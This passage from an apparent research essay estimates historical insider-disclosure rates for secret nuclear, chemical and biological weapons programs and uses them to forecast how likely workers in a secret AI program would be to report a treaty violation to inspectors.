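| Program | Broad count | Yearly rate | Narrow count | Yearly rate |
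|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli nuclear weapons | 2,700 people for 20 years | 1 in 54,000 | 150 people for 20 years | 1 in 3,000 |
| Novichok nerve agents | 3,000 people for 21 years (guess) | 1 in 63,000 | 300 people for 21 years (guess) | 1 in 6,300 |
| Soviet biological weapons | 30,000 people for 15 years | 1 in 450,000 | 400 people for 15 years | 1 in 6,000 |

The highest rate is 150 times the lowest. The range resembles Grimes's, but that is weak support for either, since these programs were also selected because somebody exposed them. The narrow count for Pasechnik especially inflates the rate, because it covers only the one institute whose director defected.

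Including programs that no insider exposed would lower the rates. South Africa built six nuclear weapons, which President F. W. de Klerk officially disclosed in 1993, after the country had dismantled them. If 400 people worked on those weapons for 15 years, which is another guess, they add 6,000 person-years without a public disclosure by an insider. Adding these to the narrow count for Dimona would cut the rate from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 9,000.

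At least four people who worked on the Manhattan Project passed technical secrets to Soviet intelligence. One of them, the young physicist Theodore Hall, later explained that he had feared an American monopoly on the bomb. AI Frontiers reports that the project's staff peaked at nearly 129,000. If the average over three years was half that, these four amount to about one leaker per 48,000 workers per year. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* notes that the US government itself published a detailed history of the project five days after it bombed Hiroshima.

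### From a disclosure to an inspection

All these rates are based on disclosures, but a treaty inspector needs a report that arrives in time, that people believe, and that says where to look.

Vanunu spoke when Israel already had a large arsenal, and Pasechnik spoke about 15 years after the violation began. Whistleblowers in other fields have been quicker. In Beri and Baker's sample, at least 67% first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it. Ongoing wrongdoing with a known end lasted a median of about three years. But half of the whistleblowers reported first to someone inside their own organization, which in a secret program would alert the managers before any inspector heard of it.

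Nuclear inspectors have benefited from how long it takes to build a bomb. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), they repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities, but the programs behind those facilities all ended or came to light before they produced a weapon. Inspectors of AI may have less time, because a cluster of 1,000 H100 chips could exceed the training limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues in about 12 days.

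People don't always believe a true report. Hagen points out that Edward Snowden was not the first person to describe the NSA's mass surveillance. Mark Klein, a technician at the phone company AT&T, had done so in 2006, and the NSA employees Thomas Drake and Bill Binney had also come forward, with little effect. Snowden had documents to support his account. Even a well-placed witness may not be enough to stop a program. After Pasechnik defected, Britain and the United States confronted the Soviet leadership in private. Soviet officials denied everything and obstructed visitors to four sites in January 1991. Russia admitted the program only in 1992.

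Mirzayanov's case shows how caution can make a report less useful. His article gave no formulas, which helped save him from prison. He published the chemical structures in 2008, and the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention did not add Novichok agents to its list of controlled chemicals until 2019, the year after a Novichok attack in Salisbury, England.

The most valuable detail an AI worker could reveal may be an address. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that of 20.2 million AI chips produced, on the order of a million might remain unaccounted for after further tracing. A worker who names the building where such chips are kept spares inspectors the search for them. A report about banned research would be harder to confirm, because that research needs few chips.

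The formula also leaves out leaders who never start a program because they fear exposure. If exposure would harm a government four times as much as a successful program would benefit it, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of exposure passes 20%, because at that point the expected loss (0.2 × 4) equals the expected gain (0.8 × 1). A modest leak rate could therefore prevent many violations. But the programs that went ahead would be the ones whose leaders trusted their staff most, so those programs would leak less often than average.

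### A range of forecasts

The forecasts below are for a three-year program and assume that each yearly rate applies to everyone who knows the secret. The three sizes stand for a closed core team that relies heavily on automation, a research staff like the one Aschenbrenner imagined, and a program whose builders, guards and suppliers also know enough to report. The first two rates are the lowest and highest from the weapons programs above. The third is ten times the second, with the factor of ten being a guess to allow for workers who believe the program could kill them and have a protected way to report it.

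| Assumption | 30 people | 300 people | 3,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest historical rate (1 in 450,000 a year) | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% |
| Highest historical rate (1 in 3,000) | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| Ten times the highest (1 in 300) | 26% | 95% | Nearly 100% |
| Equal weight on all three rates | 10% | 40% | 66% |
| Equal weight, and only half of reports are usable | 5% | 31% | 60% |

The three rates are weighted equally because it is not known which is right, and this has the same effect as shared willingness. For 300 people, putting the average rate into the formula would give a 67% chance that someone speaks, but averaging the three forecasts gives 40%, because a single program has only one of these rates and two of them are low.

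The chance that someone speaks depends heavily on how many people know, which a government can partly control. Cutting the group from 300 to 30 lowers the equal-weight forecast from 40% to 10%. Expanding it to 3,000 raises the forecast to 66%, although the guards and electricians in a larger group might be less likely to speak than researchers.

Doubts about whether a report would be usable matter less. If inspectors could act on only half the reports, the forecast for 300 people would fall from 40% to 31%. The drop is this small because, if the rate of speaking is high, several people would probably come forward, and inspectors would need only one usable report.

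The individual rate affects the forecast most. The rates in the table differ by a factor of 1,500, compared with 100 for the group sizes, and much of the equal-weight forecast comes from the highest rate. With 300 people, reducing that rate's weight from one-third to one-tenth lowers the forecast from 40% to 21%, and dropping the rate lowers it to 13%. The forecast therefore depends mainly on whether fear of AI would make people inside a secret program much more willing to speak than the scientists who built nuclear, chemical and biological weapons were.
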